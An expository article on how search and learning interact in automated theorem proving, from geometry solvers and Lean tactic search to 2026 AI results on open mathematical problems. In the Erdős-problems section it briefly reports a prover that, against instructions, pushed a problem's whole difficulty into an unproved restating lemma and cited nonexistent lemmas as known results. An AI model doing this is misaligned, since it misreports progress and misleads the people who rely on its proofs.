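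In Kaliszyk and colleagues' tests, the conventional connection prover solved 35.6% of the full set of 32,524 problems with 200,000 inferences, 41.4% with 2 million and 42.9% with 4 million. Each doubling of the search added less than two percentage points, so a modest increase in the number of theorems proved can represent a very large reduction in search. rlCoP solved 49.9% of the unseen problems with 200,000 inferences. If the conventional prover kept improving at the same rate, it would need roughly 300 to 500 times as many inferences to reach that figure, though nobody has run it for long enough to check.

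Difficulty is less evenly spread in some collections. The doubling on Mizar problems suggests that many of them were only slightly too hard for the default strategy, perhaps because of how they were translated. Far fewer Isabelle problems were that close to being solved.

Provers can also solve more problems by running several strategies in turn. A strategy is a fixed combination of settings, and a problem that takes hours with one may take a second with another. Chvalovský and colleagues searched for useful strategies for 20 days, both with and without neural guidance, and arranged them into schedules. With about ten seconds per problem, a schedule that included guided strategies solved 76.1% of the TPTP problems, compared with 67.8% for unguided strategies alone. When both schedules ran to the end, which took half an hour or more per problem, the advantage shrank to 4.1% more problems,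 and the unguided strategies solved 96% of the problems that either kind could solve.

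## Olympiad mathematics: AlphaGeometry, AlphaProof and Aristotle

Each year the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) sets the world's best school-age mathematicians six problems in algebra, number theory, combinatorics and geometry. The proofs often depend on something the problem does not mention, such as an extra point in a figure or a new function. A premise selector can rank every fact in a finite library, but the branching factor is infinite when a proof needs a new point or function. A prover therefore has to generate promising options instead of ranking them all. In 2024 and 2025, systems that used language models to do this reached the standard of Olympiad medallists.

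### Deduction from a fixed figure

Much of a geometry proof is nearly mechanical, because with a fixed set of points a program can work out the consequences of the given facts without choosing which to pursue. *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a deduction engine that does this with two parts. One applies geometric rules of the form "if X, then Y" to every set of points that fits. The other writes equalities between angles, lengths and ratios as linear equations and finds their consequences by Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving such equations. For example, from a − b = b − c, b − c = c − e and d − c = a − d, it deduces that b = d. Each part passes its results to the other until neither produces anything new, which takes between a few seconds and a few minutes.

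The engine can finish because the number of possible facts is limited. A statement such as "these four points lie on a circle" involves a fixed number of points, so the number of such statements grows as a power of the number of points in the diagram, not exponentially. But in the worst case, the original engine's search for similar triangles grew as the eighth power, so doubling the number of points could multiply that part of the work by 256.

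Deduction alone cannot add a point to the figure. Suppose a triangle has AB = AC and the task is to prove that the angles at B and C are equal. The engine finds no proof from the three original points. If someone adds D, the midpoint of BC, the triangles ABD and ACD have three pairs of equal sides. They are therefore congruent, so the angles at B and C are equal.

Such an addition, called an auxiliary construction, can be a midpoint, an intersection, a reflection, the centre of a circle or many other things. Even a few kinds of construction produce a large search tree. A figure with ten points has 45 possible midpoints. Adding one raises the number to 55, and adding another raises it to 66, so a program that adds only midpoints has 163,350 ways to add three in succession. Most of them are useless, and the engine has to run again to test each one.

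### AlphaGeometry

AlphaGeometry, which Trinh and colleagues built at Google DeepMind, uses a language model to propose points. It solves a problem in a loop:

1. The engine deduces everything it can. If it reaches the goal, the program stops.
2. The model reads the problem and the points added so far, and proposes 32 constructions, such as "D is the midpoint of BC".
3. The engine adds each proposal to its own copy of the figure and deduces everything it can from the result.
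4. If no copy reaches the goal, the program keeps up to 512 of the figures that the model scored highest and returns to step 2 with each of them.

This method is called beam search, and AlphaGeometry runs it for up to 16 rounds. In the example with two equal sides, the loop ends as soon as the model proposes the midpoint. AlphaGeometry added three points to solve a hard problem from the 2015 IMO.

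The model learned without human proofs. Trinh and colleagues generated nearly a billion random sets of starting facts, ran the engine on them and traced each conclusion back to the facts it depended on. Some proofs used points that weren't needed to construct the objects in the statement. In one example, the engine used points D and E to prove that two lines are perpendicular, although both lines can be constructed without them. The program then moved D and E from the problem to the start of the proof, which created a training exercise in finding the right points to add.

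Making such an exercise is much easier than solving one, because the engine starts with the useful points already in the figure. The process produced 100 million different theorems, about nine million of which needed added points. It ran for 72 hours on 100,000 processor workers, equivalent to about 820 years on a single worker. The model was small, with 151 million parameters.

Trinh and colleagues tested AlphaGeometry on 30 IMO problems from 2000 onwards. Its deduction engine alone solved 14. With points proposed by GPT-4, a general-purpose language model, the engine solved 15, and with older hand-written rules for adding points it solved 18. AlphaGeometry solved 25, close to the 25.9 that an average gold medallist would have solved.

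AlphaGeometry needed only a small part of its search to achieve most of this gain. It still solved 21 problems when Trinh and colleagues kept 8 figures per round instead of 512, and also when they kept 512 but stopped after two rounds. Two rounds allow at most 32 + 32², or 1,056, constructions. The full 16 rounds allow about 230,000, more than 200 times as many, and AlphaGeometry solved only four more problems with them.

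### AlphaGeometry 2

Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues (2025) improved every part of the system in *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2*. They extended its formal language to cover 88% of the IMO geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, up from 66%. They also made the engine more than 300 times faster, cutting the time for a test on 25 problems from about 20 minutes to 3.4 seconds. The new program runs several searches at once, some wide and shallow and others narrow and deep, and the searches share any facts they prove about the original figure.

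AlphaGeometry 2 solved all 30 of the original test problems and 42 of a larger set of 50, compared with 40.9 for an average gold medallist. It also solved 20 of the 30 hardest problems that experts had nominated for the IMO but that were never used.

The engine alone solved 16 of the 50 problems, and the system solved another 26 by adding points that the model proposed. Without tree search, the model's single most probable proposal was enough for only 2 of those 26, and 32 varied proposals were enough for 9. The rest needed a search that could build on earlier additions. For a single search tree, however, Chervonyi and colleagues found no benefit from keeping more than 128 figures per round or taking more than 32 samples from each.

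AlphaGeometry 2 makes some constructions that few people would try. In one problem, it added 13 points, most of them centres of circles. As far as Chervonyi and colleagues knew, the problem had never had a purely geometric solution. A crucial step in the proof showed that one of the new points coincided with a point already in the figure.

### How much of the gain needed learning

Other programs have since matched or beaten AlphaGeometry's score without a trained network. One approach, Wu's method from the 1970s, avoids the choice of points. It gives every point coordinates, turns the given facts and the goal into polynomial equations, and uses algebra to check whether the goal follows. Like the colouring of the checkerboard, this removes a search by describing the problem differently. In principle the method can settle all 30 test problems, but the polynomials can become too large to handle.

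Trinh and colleagues had reported that Wu's method solved ten of the problems. Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) repeated the test on a laptop for *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists* and solved 15 problems, 14 of them within five seconds each. The laptop ran out of memory within five minutes on the others that they could translate. Wu's method and AlphaGeometry's deduction engine together solved 21 problems, and Wu's method also solved two that AlphaGeometry had missed. Wu's method does not produce a proof that a person can easily follow.

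A more direct test of learning is to keep the same deduction engine and change only the source of the added points. *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (Duan, Liang and colleagues, 2025) presents an engine about 20 times faster than AlphaGeometry's. The engine solved 25 of the 30 problems with random points, and 28 when a program called HAGeo chose the points using simple handwritten rules.

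HAGeo looks for coincidences in a numerical drawing of the figure. If three lines meet at one point, or the midpoint of two points falls on an existing circle, that point becomes a candidate to add to the figure. Each attempt adds several candidates chosen at random, and the engine then deduces what it can. Finding the coincidences takes little computation, and they help to separate the few useful points from the unlimited number of useless ones.

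| System | Source of added points | Problems solved out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGeometry's engine alone | none | 14 |
| AlphaGeometry's engine with older rules | hand-written rules | 18 |
| AlphaGeometry's engine and Wu's method | none | 21 |
| AlphaGeometry | language model | 25 |
| Faster engine with random points | chance | 25 |
| AlphaGeometry and Wu's method | language model | 27 |
| HAGeo | hand-written rules | 28 |
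| AlphaGeometry 2 | several language models | 30 |

Duan and colleagues also found a mistake in one of AlphaGeometry's published proofs, which assumes without proof that three points lie on a line. They therefore put its score at 24.

Thirty problems are too few to show which of the good methods is better, and most of these are fairly easy by Olympiad standards. Duan and colleagues assembled 409 more, with difficulty ratings from users of a mathematics website. The table shows the percentage solved at each level. Random points and HAGeo each had 2,048 attempts per problem.

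| Difficulty | Problems | AlphaGeometry | Random points | HAGeo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 161 | 73.3% | 78.9% | 87.6% |
| 3–4 | 112 | 39.3% | 55.4% | 77.7% |
| 4–5 | 71 | 18.3% | 18.3% | 40.8% |
| 5–6 | 43 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 11.6% |
| 6–7 | 22 | 0% | 0% | 4.5% |
| All | 409 | 43.3% | 49.9% | 64.3% |

Judgement about which points to add clearly matters. Replacing random points with HAGeo's rules raised the overall success rate by 14.4 percentage points, while quadrupling the number of random attempts raised it by only 3.4. But the judgement in those rules came from people who knew some geometry rather than from training.

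The comparison is unfair to AlphaGeometry in two ways. Its model had to work with its own slower engine, and Duan and colleagues kept only 16 figures per round so that the search would fit on their machine. They did not try the model with the faster engine, so the results don't show how its proposals compare with HAGeo's. Still, AlphaGeometry's original gain, from 14 problems to 25, did not require learning, because a fast enough engine could test random points until some of them worked.

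The strongest case for learning comes from the systems that solved all 30 problems. Besides AlphaGeometry 2, these include TongGeometry, which solved 28 with a trained policy and 30 when its developers added a value function. Learning also now requires less computation and training data. In *Euclid-Omni*, Li, Bi and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to restore points removed from artificial problems, much as Trinh and colleagues had done. They report results competitive with AlphaGeometry's from orders of magnitude less of both.

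### Searching for tactics in Lean

In most of mathematics, no engine can quickly deduce everything worth knowing from a set of facts, so a prover working in Lean has to search for deductions as well as new objects. Its moves are tactics, and there are unlimited possible tactics because each can contain any mathematical expression. For instance, to prove that a number with a given property exists, the prover may have to name one.

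The tree searches in AlphaProof and Aristotle follow an approach that Lample, Lachaux and colleagues (2022) introduced in *HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving*. The approach adapts Monte Carlo tree search, the method AlphaGo used, to Lean and two other formal systems. A language model acts as the policy and generates a limited number of tactics for each goal. If none works, the failure does little to show what to try next.

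A tactic can also split a goal into several. For example, a prover can use induction on k to prove that n ≤ m implies n + k ≤ m + k, which leaves the case k = 0 and the step from k to k + 1 as new goals. The prover needs only one tactic that works, but it must then prove every goal that the tactic creates. This resembles proving that a game is won, as if an opponent chose which of the new goals the prover had to prove.

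HyperTree Proof Search repeats three steps:

1. Starting from the theorem, follow the most promising tactic at each goal. Where a tactic has created several goals, continue into all of them at once, until every branch ends in a goal that is either proved or new.
2. For each new goal, ask the model for tactics and run them in Lean. Discard those that Lean rejects and add the goals created by the others to the tree.
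3. Estimate the probability that the prover can prove each new goal, and use these estimates to update the values of the tactics that led there.

The value of a tactic is the product of the values of the goals it creates. If a tactic creates two goals, and the prover has a 0.8 chance of proving one and a 0.5 chance of proving the other, the tactic's value is 0.4. Ten goals at 0.9 each give only 0.35, so the estimate falls as more goals remain to be proved. Lample and colleagues multiply the values because they assume, for simplicity, that success on one goal is independent of success on the others.

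The value estimate was useful but not essential. Without it, the program proved 52.2% of test theorems in Metamath, another formal language, instead of 57.4%, and 65.6% of a set of mathematical identities instead of 78.1%. It proved even fewer of the identities, 63.1%, when it used an estimate trained to treat every goal that the search had not yet proved as unprovable.

The choice of training examples mattered even more. The system proved 37.5% of the identities when its policy was trained, much as AlphaZero's is, to favour the tactics that the search preferred. It proved 78.1% when the policy was trained only on the shortest proofs of the goals that the search had solved. plCoP's developers had likewise found that failed attempts added mostly noise.

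### AlphaProof and the 2024 Olympiad

AlphaProof combines a language model with AlphaZero's training loop. According to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), a second model first translated about one million problems from ordinary language into a large library of formal statements in Lean. AlphaProof then searched for a proof or disproof of each statement and trained on every proof it found, which improved its ability to solve harder problems. In the weeks before the competition, it proved or disproved millions of statements. Even a mistranslated problem can be useful for training, because a false statement may have a short disproof.

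For the hardest problems, AlphaProof continues to train while it is working on them. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning*, call this test-time reinforcement learning:

1. Generate variants of the target problem, which can run into the millions.
2. Search for proofs of the variants and of the problem itself.
3. Train the model on the proofs found.
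4. Repeat with the improved model until it proves the original problem.

At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one number theory problem. One of these was the competition's hardest problem, which only five of the 609 contestants solved. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem 19 seconds after receiving a formal version of it. It proved the relation between two distant angles by adding one point, E, on an existing line so that angle AEB is a right angle. Neither system solved either combinatorics problem.

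Together the systems scored 28 out of 42 points, one short of a gold medal. They were much slower than the students, who had two sessions of four and a half hours. The systems solved one problem within minutes but took up to three days on others. People had also translated all the problems into formal language beforehand.

Google DeepMind did not say in its announcement how much of the result came from training on variants and how much a longer search would have achieved without it. There is good reason to expect the training to help, because a few steps to which the model assigns very low probabilities can account for most of the computation in a search. If practice on similar problems raises the probability of two such steps from one in a thousand to one in ten, a search with a fixed model could need 10,000 times as much computation to find the same proof.

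An experiment by Lample and colleagues comes closer to a direct measurement. Their program repeatedly tried to prove a set of Metamath theorems whose proofs it had never seen. With a fixed model, the share of theorems it proved levelled off at 66%. When they retrained the model on its own successes as it worked, the share passed 74% after seven days, with the same number of attempts. On the identities, a fixed model never exceeded 36%, while the full version with retraining reached 91.3%. These results show that attempts can be much more productive when the model learns from them, but the figures don't transfer directly to AlphaProof, because these systems practised on a whole collection of theorems rather than on variants of one problem.

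### Aristotle's search and planning

A year later, a system from the company Harmonic solved five of the six problems at the 2025 IMO, enough for a gold medal. *Aristotle* (Harmonic Team, 2025) describes the system's three parts: a tree search in Lean, a planner that works in ordinary language, and a geometry solver. People translated the six problems into formal statements, and the system did the rest.

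Aristotle's search uses a model with more than 200 billion parameters both to propose tactics and to estimate the value of a goal. It differs from HyperTree Proof Search in several ways. When a tactic creates several goals, Aristotle first works on the one that looks hardest, which avoids wasting effort on the easier ones if that goal turns out to be hopeless. It can also try to prove the negation of a goal and, if it succeeds, abandon every branch that depends on the original. It merges goals that differ only superficially, much as KataGo merges positions reached by different orders of moves.

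Aristotle samples a number of tactics from the model, groups those that have the same effect in Lean, and counts how often each effect occurs. It uses these counts instead of the probabilities that the model assigns to the text of each tactic. The same step can often be written in several ways, so the probability of any one version understates how likely the step is.

Aristotle's model can also reason in ordinary language before it chooses a tactic, spending more time on some goals than on others. Expanding a single node can therefore take far more computation than in the older provers, so the number of expansions is a poor guide to how Aristotle's total computation compares with theirs.

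The planner tries to break the problem into parts that the search can manage:

1. Write an informal proof.
2. Rewrite it as a sequence of lemmas, each with a very short proof.
3. Translate the lemmas into Lean and correct any errors that Lean reports.
4. Search for a proof of each lemma and then of the theorem, which can use the lemmas already proved.
5. If the theorem remains unproved, mark which lemmas succeeded, write new ones and return to step 3.

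When the lemmas are right, the work of separate searches adds up instead of multiplying. The search can waste time on wrong lemmas, but they cannot lead to a false proof because Lean checks the result. The informal proofs do contain mistakes. In a problem about sequences of whole numbers, Aristotle's draft treated a sequence that decreases at some point as one that decreases at every step. Aristotle kept the main idea and repaired the argument while turning it into Lean. In another problem, about a two-player game, Aristotle defined a function that does not appear in the problem, k√2/(2k − 1), and used it to work out who could force a win.

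Aristotle's geometry solver follows AlphaGeometry's design but has a new deduction engine, Yuclid, which is up to 500 times faster than the original. Without any added points, Yuclid solves 17 of the 30 test problems, compared with 14 for AlphaGeometry's engine. While developing Yuclid, the team looked through automatically generated problems for small ones that needed an extra point, and made several of them into new deduction rules. These rules let Yuclid draw the same conclusions without a search for the extra point.

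The Harmonic Team call the tree search the most fundamental part of Aristotle and say it can prove many Olympiad and university problems by itself. They report that adding the planner improves meaningfully on search alone. For their best results at the IMO, they needed the large model, many planners in parallel on different informal proofs, and several rounds of revision. They do not say how many of the five problems the search would have solved without a plan.

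Aristotle also trains during a competition, on its attempts at the main problem and at the lemmas. The team reports that, before the IMO, this training let it solve difficult problems that the original model had failed to solve with the same search budget. This comparison bears directly on what the training adds beyond more search, but the team gives no figures. They found the training especially useful for problems with unfamiliar definitions, because the model could learn from its first attempts how to combine the basic facts about them.

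ByteDance's Seed-Prover also reached gold-medal standard with formal proofs in 2025, but instead of using tree search, it writes a whole proof and revises it until Lean accepts it. Like Aristotle, it breaks problems into lemmas and, in later attempts, uses the ones it has already proved. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) notes that Google's Gemini Deep Think and an experimental OpenAI model each solved five of the 2025 problems in ordinary language, without a formal proof checker. None of the AI systems that reached gold-medal standard that year solved the sixth problem.

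## Language models that write whole proofs

AlphaProof and Aristotle ask a model for one tactic at a time, while a separate program keeps track of the search tree. Seed-Prover and many other recent provers leave out the tree. The language model writes an entire proof, Lean checks it, and the model revises whatever Lean rejects:

1. The model reads the theorem, reasons about it in ordinary language and writes a complete proof in Lean.
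2. Lean checks the proof. If it finds no errors, the program stops.
3. Otherwise Lean reports where the proof fails and why. A tactic may have left part of the goal unproved, for instance, or the proof may refer to a lemma that does not exist.
4. The model reads these messages and either corrects the proof or writes a new one. The program then returns to step 2.

The model can also write an outline first. Lean accepts the word "sorry" as a placeholder for a missing proof, so the model can check that a theorem follows from certain lemmas before it tries to prove the lemmas.

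This approach works well on competition problems. According to *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026), Seed-Prover 1.5 solved 11 of the 12 problems in the 2025 Putnam competition for undergraduates. Two other Lean agents, AxiomProver and Numina-Lean-Agent, solved all 12.

### Where the search went

A prover without a search tree still searches, most obviously by trying again. If each attempt succeeds with probability π, the prover needs 1/π attempts on average. With d steps per attempt, it writes an average of d/π steps. This matches the bound for Levin tree search, except that π is now the total probability of all correct proofs the model might write, rather than the probability of a single one. At a probability of 0.9 per step, a 20-step proof takes about eight attempts, but a 200-step proof takes about 1.4 billion, so fresh attempts alone are impractical for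 long proofs.

Revision lets the prover keep the parts of a failed attempt that work. *Compile to Compress* treats this as a tree search over whole proofs. The root is the theorem, and every other node is a failed proof. Expanding the root means writing a new proof, and expanding any other node means repairing the proof at that node. Repair is the better choice if one revision is more likely to fix a failed proof than a new attempt is to succeed.

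The researchers tested this with Goedel, a prover with 32 billion parameters, allowing 64 attempts per problem. On 26 problems of medium difficulty, fresh attempts solved 77% and repeated repair solved 62%. On the 38 hardest, fresh attempts solved 11%, repair solved 13% and a random mixture of the two solved 18%. Most individual errors remained after revision. On the hardest problems, the model fixed about 4% of the errors in which Lean could not infer a required property, but fewer than 0.1% of the failures of a common tactic for linear inequalities.

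Lemmas divide a long proof into shorter ones, so the total search is the sum of the searches for each part rather than their product. This works only if the model proposes lemmas that are easier to prove than the theorem, which it often fails to do on open problems.

Some of the search takes place during training, which is another case of amortised search. The original Goedel model solved 32 of 660 past Putnam problems with 64 fresh attempts at each. Mixing repairs with fresh attempts raised this to 46. Training the model on example repairs explained by another model added only one more. The researchers then ran the model on a large set of training problems, kept the repairs that worked and trained it on those. After this, it solved 63 of the Putnam problems with the same number of attempts.

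### How a chain of reasoning can be a search

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and cannot change what it has written, so in that sense it follows a single path. But the text can describe trying an idea, finding that it fails and returning to an earlier point. The model chooses each token based on everything it has written so far, so the text acts as the memory of the search.

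Suppose the task is to make 24 from the numbers 4, 9, 10 and 13, using each once. A model might start with 13 − 10 = 3, which leaves 3, 4 and 9. It tries 3 × 4 = 12, rejects this because 12 and 9 cannot make 24, and goes back to 3, 4 and 9. It then tries 9 − 3 = 6, and 6 × 4 = 24. This is a depth-first search with one backtrack. The model tried one first operation and two second operations, while a program that tried everything would have 36 choices for the first operation, 18 for the second and 6 for the third, or 3,888 sequences.

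Reasoning of this kind can use failures in a way that ordinary tree search does not. If several attempts to bound a sum fail for the same reason, the model can write down the reason and drop the whole approach. In Levin tree search, a failure in one branch leaves the policy's probabilities in every other branch unchanged. But Levin tree search is certain to return to a neglected branch eventually, while a reasoning model may never return to it and may repeat an idea that has already failed.

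This makes the amount of search hard to measure. One attempt may go straight to the proof while another discards hundreds of ideas first, yet both count as one node. Researchers therefore often compare provers by how many tokens they use or what those tokens cost. They cannot convert either figure into an effective branching factor, because the options the model passed over do not appear anywhere.

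### Provers with and without a tree at equal budgets

Three comparisons from 2026 hold the budget fixed and vary whether the prover keeps an explicit tree. Ousherovitch and Tewari gave every method 256 expansions, where an expansion is one tactic and its check in Lean. Without a tree, the prover made independent attempts from the start of the theorem. They also tried search-aware training, which adjusts the model to a particular search method and budget. *Compile to Compress* compared fresh attempts with a tree of repairs.

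The remaining comparison comes from Jain, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *LEVER*. Their prover spends money where it expects to need the least:

1. A language model writes a proof of the theorem that may rest on a few unproved lemmas.
2. A value function estimates how many dollars it will cost to prove each lemma.
3. The program works on the plan with the lowest estimated total. If a new plan looks much cheaper than the current one, it asks the model for another.
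4. As the program pays for proofs, it combines the original estimates with the actual costs.

This value function predicts how much work a proof will take, much like the proof cost network that Wu and colleagues used for killall-Go. Jain and colleagues compared LEVER with an open-source agent that uses the same language model but keeps the whole proof in one long conversation.

| Test | Budget per problem | Solved without a tree | Solved with a tree |
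|---|---|---|---|
| 458 library theorems, standard training | 256 expansions | 21.2% | 23.8% |
| The same theorems, search-aware training | 256 expansions | 26.6% | 25.1% |
| 660 Putnam problems | 256 attempts | 6.7% | 16.7% |
| 80 harder Putnam problems | $3 | 80.0% | 96.3% |

On the library theorems, the tree-search figures are for best-first search. Under standard training, Monte Carlo tree search solved 20.3%, slightly less than independent attempts. After search-aware training, independent attempts solved slightly more than best-first search. With the simpler training described earlier, which takes account of the budget but not the search method, best-first search solved more, at 26.9% against 25.1%. The library's proofs of these theorems were at most five steps long, so a tree could save little work. In a separate experiment with looser time limits, the benefit of search-aware training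 for best-first search grew from 4.4 percentage points at 16 expansions to 6.9 at 256, although the test at 256 covered slightly fewer theorems.

In the test on 660 Putnam problems, nearly all the gain came from repairing proofs rather than from judging which ones to repair. Choosing nodes at random solved 104 problems, and choosing them with a value function solved 110. With 64 attempts per problem, both methods solved 63. The value function cut the search from 45 nodes to 5 on one problem, but these totals suggest that such large savings are unusual.

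LEVER's advantage also comes mostly from reading less text, rather than from good judgement about plans. It cost $0.95 per problem on average, against $1.44 for the single-conversation agent, counting each failure as the full $3. The agent reread its long history at every turn, which came to 42 million tokens per problem. LEVER gave each lemma its own short conversation and read 17.9 million, though it wrote more. It sometimes rejected a plan on the value function's estimates alone, before working on any of the lemmas, but Jain and colleagues describe this as rare. They also chose the problems by how much the single-conversation agent had previously spent on them, which may favour LEVER a little.

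*IneqAgent* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses Monte Carlo tree search to choose lemmas for proving inequalities. It solved 175 of 186 problems. Its average cost was lower than that of an agent that used the same language model directly, but each system's average covers only the problems it solved. IneqAgent can also send suitable goals to algebra programs, so the tree search may account for only part of the difference.

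### Erdős problems and integer sequences

Open problems are a harder test, because nobody knows in advance whether a short proof exists. Thomas Bloom's website collects more than a thousand problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and his collaborators. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026) ran a system called AlphaProof Nexus on the 353 of these problems that had been stated in Lean. It solved nine, including two that had been open for 56 years. It also proved 44 of 492 conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS).

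The full version of the system combines several kinds of search. Many copies of a Gemini model write and revise proofs, saving unfinished ones in a shared collection. A cheaper model compares the unfinished proofs and rates their promise, and a rule related to AlphaGo's determines which to develop next. The copies can also send individual lemmas to AlphaProof.

One of the nine problems concerns two sets of whole numbers: those written with only the digits 0 and 1 in base 3, and those written with only 0 and 1 in base 4. The question is whether sums of one number from each set make up at least some fixed positive share of the whole numbers up to N, however large N becomes. Up to N, the first set has about N^0.63 members and the second about N^0.5. That gives more than enough pairs to reach every number, but counting pairs does not settle the question because different pairs can have the same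 sum.

The system proved that the answer is no. In a run that Tsoukalas and colleagues reproduce, AlphaProof quickly proved three simple lemmas about the sizes of the sets but failed on a fourth, which contained the real difficulty. The language model judged this lemma too large and proposed looking at places where a power of 3 is close to a power of 4 (as 243 is to 256) and bounding the gaps between sums there. After a few revisions, AlphaProof proved all the smaller lemmas.

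Tsoukalas and colleagues then tried simpler versions of the system on the nine problems. The most basic version, in which copies of the model worked independently with only Lean's error messages to guide them, solved all nine. The full version cost between a fifth and a half as much on two of the hardest problems, but about twice as much on the others, because they didn't need its extra machinery.

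Neither AlphaProof by itself, using tree search, nor the basic system with smaller Gemini models solved any of the nine. On these problems, a strong enough language model mattered more than how the search was organised. Tsoukalas and colleagues did not report running the basic system on the other 344 problems, so the comparison leaves out any that it might have solved and the full system missed.

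The successful proofs cost a few hundred dollars each, not counting the money spent on problems the system failed to solve. It could spend up to 3,000 rounds of writing and revision on each of those, so finding out which problems were tractable was itself a large search.

In its failed attempts, the system often put the whole difficulty of a problem into one unproved lemma that restated the theorem in slightly different words, even when instructed not to. In other cases it relied on nonexistent lemmas that it described as known results. An outline built on such lemmas can look nearly complete when almost all the search remains to be done.

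Later work has used simpler systems from the start. The agent in *OEIS Open* (2026) has a command line, a text editor and a tool that reports how much of its budget remains. It works on each conjecture until it finds a proof or disproof or reaches a spending limit. The limit is usually $50 per conjecture, but $200 for a smaller set.

### OpenAI's results of August and October 2026

On 1 August 2026 OpenAI published solutions by Astra, an unreleased model, to ten well-known open problems, all with proofs in Lean. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the tokens needed to find the solutions would have cost about $2,000 in total, or around $200 per problem, which is similar to the cost of the Erdős proofs. But OpenAI did not say how many other problems it had tried Astra on. A comment in the newsletter Understanding AI notes that the model had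 failed on some, including Millennium Prize problems.

In October OpenAI disclosed that it had tried an unreleased model on about 4,000 open problems, and it posted solutions or progress on 372. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that 63% of the 372 were full solutions and another 27% settled special cases. OpenAI soon withdrew three of the manuscripts, and 14 others needed repairs. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026), reports that the model mostly received a single prompt per problem. Each result took an average of "3 hours" of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computation. Leech and colleagues very roughly convert this to 1 to 20 million tokens, or $100 to $1,000.

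Later that month OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI published the proof, with a version in Lean, alongside *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026). The result implies two other central conjectures in every dimension, including the Kakeya conjecture, which is about how small a space a needle can turn around in. Human mathematicians had proved the three-dimensional case of Kakeya only in 2025.

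Many mathematicians would have expected such problems to take years of exploration. Working mathematicians, too, can now get results in an afternoon. Anderson (2026), in *Mathematics in the Dark Forest*, describes the new routine with some irony: a mathematician pastes in a conjecture, adds a few words of encouragement and waits an hour or two.

A rough calculation shows how little blind search this allows. If one attempt takes 100,000 tokens, twenty million tokens allow 200 attempts. To have a good chance of success within that budget, the model must find a proof in at least about one attempt in 200, so repeated attempts can supply only about 7.6 bits of information. Specifying a 20-step proof with 50 equally likely options at each step takes 113 bits. For the problems the model solved reliably, its training and its reasoning within each attempt must have supplied almost all the missing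 information.

OpenAI has not published enough to separate these two contributions. Only ten of the October results came with their prompts and a summary of what the model had tried. For the rest, nobody outside the company knows how many attempts the model made, how long it reasoned or how many ideas it discarded. A model could produce the same manuscript whether it found the main idea at once or worked through a thousand bad ideas in its reasoning first. Some of the 372 may also have been long shots. If a model has a 1% chance on each of 1,000 problems, it will solve about ten of them, and a reader who sees only those proofs could easily overestimate its judgement.

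The figures also leave out search by people. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, describes two mathematicians who worked on a problem for almost a year, using Claude and OpenAI's Codex extensively, before a breakthrough in August 2026. The cost of the final successful run would be a poor measure of the exploration behind such a result.

### Whether AI mainly finds counterexamples

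One proposed explanation for these successes is that AI is especially good at finding counterexamples. A single counterexample disproves a conjecture that every object of some kind has a certain property. A program can propose many candidates and test each one without developing a theory that covers every case.

*What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (Gowers, 2026) examined this idea in August, a few days after OpenAI announced its first ten results. Gowers pointed out that language models could also prove difficult statements, but that their most famous results were almost all counterexamples. These included the first construction of a non-sofic group (roughly, an infinite group that finite permutations cannot approximate) and the disproofs of the Jacobian and unit distance conjectures.

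Gowers also found it surprisingly hard to define "counterexample". For example, Ivan Vinogradov proved that every sufficiently large odd number is a sum of three primes. The negation is that, for every number N, some odd number above N is not a sum of three primes. Vinogradov's theorem gives an N for which this fails, so that N is a counterexample by a purely logical definition. No mathematician would call it one, because all the difficulty is in proving that every odd number above N is a sum of three primes.

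OpenAI's October release contains a similar borderline case, an algorithm that computes a Fourier transform in very slightly fewer than the usual n log n steps (Aaronson, 2026, *The Mathocalypse*). It refutes the claim that no faster method exists, but the result is also general, because the algorithm has to work for every input.

Later counts do not support the idea that AI succeeds mainly through counterexamples. Leech and colleagues classify only 78 of the 372 October results, or 21%, as counterexamples. In December, *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Among the top 300, counterexamples made up a fifth of the results by AI and a quarter of those by people over the previous decade. Both counts depend on what qualifies as a counterexample, and Gowers found that line hard to draw. Still, the comparison would hold under a different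 definition unless it affected AI and human results very differently.

The famous results of August were too few to establish a pattern, and Gowers expected his observations to become outdated quickly. The theory also had a weakness from the start, because finding a proof is itself a search for a single object that a computer can check. A counterexample has an advantage if it is much shorter than a proof or if a quick calculation can test it, but many recent counterexamples needed long proofs to show that they worked.

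### Which problems a guide can solve

Solved problems are a biased sample, because a prover with a limited budget solves only those for which its guide is good enough. Suppose the number of attempts problems require is spread evenly, on a logarithmic scale, from one to 10³⁰. A prover that can make 1,000 attempts solves a tenth of them. Every proof it finds will have needed little search, but only because the problems that need more remain unsolved. A budget ten times larger would raise the share solved to 13%, while a guide that halved every exponent would raise it to 20% on the original budget.

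Success rates on collections of open problems also depend on how people compiled them. Google DeepMind's research agent Aletheia produced results on 13 of 700 Erdős problems marked as open. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) points out that this is not the rate at which Aletheia finds proofs, since some of the 13 were solutions the agent found in existing papers, and other problems among the 700 may also have been solved already. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) credits Aletheia with solving four open problems on its own. AlphaProof Nexus's success rate of nine in 353 has a different bias, because it covers only problems that somebody had already translated into Lean.

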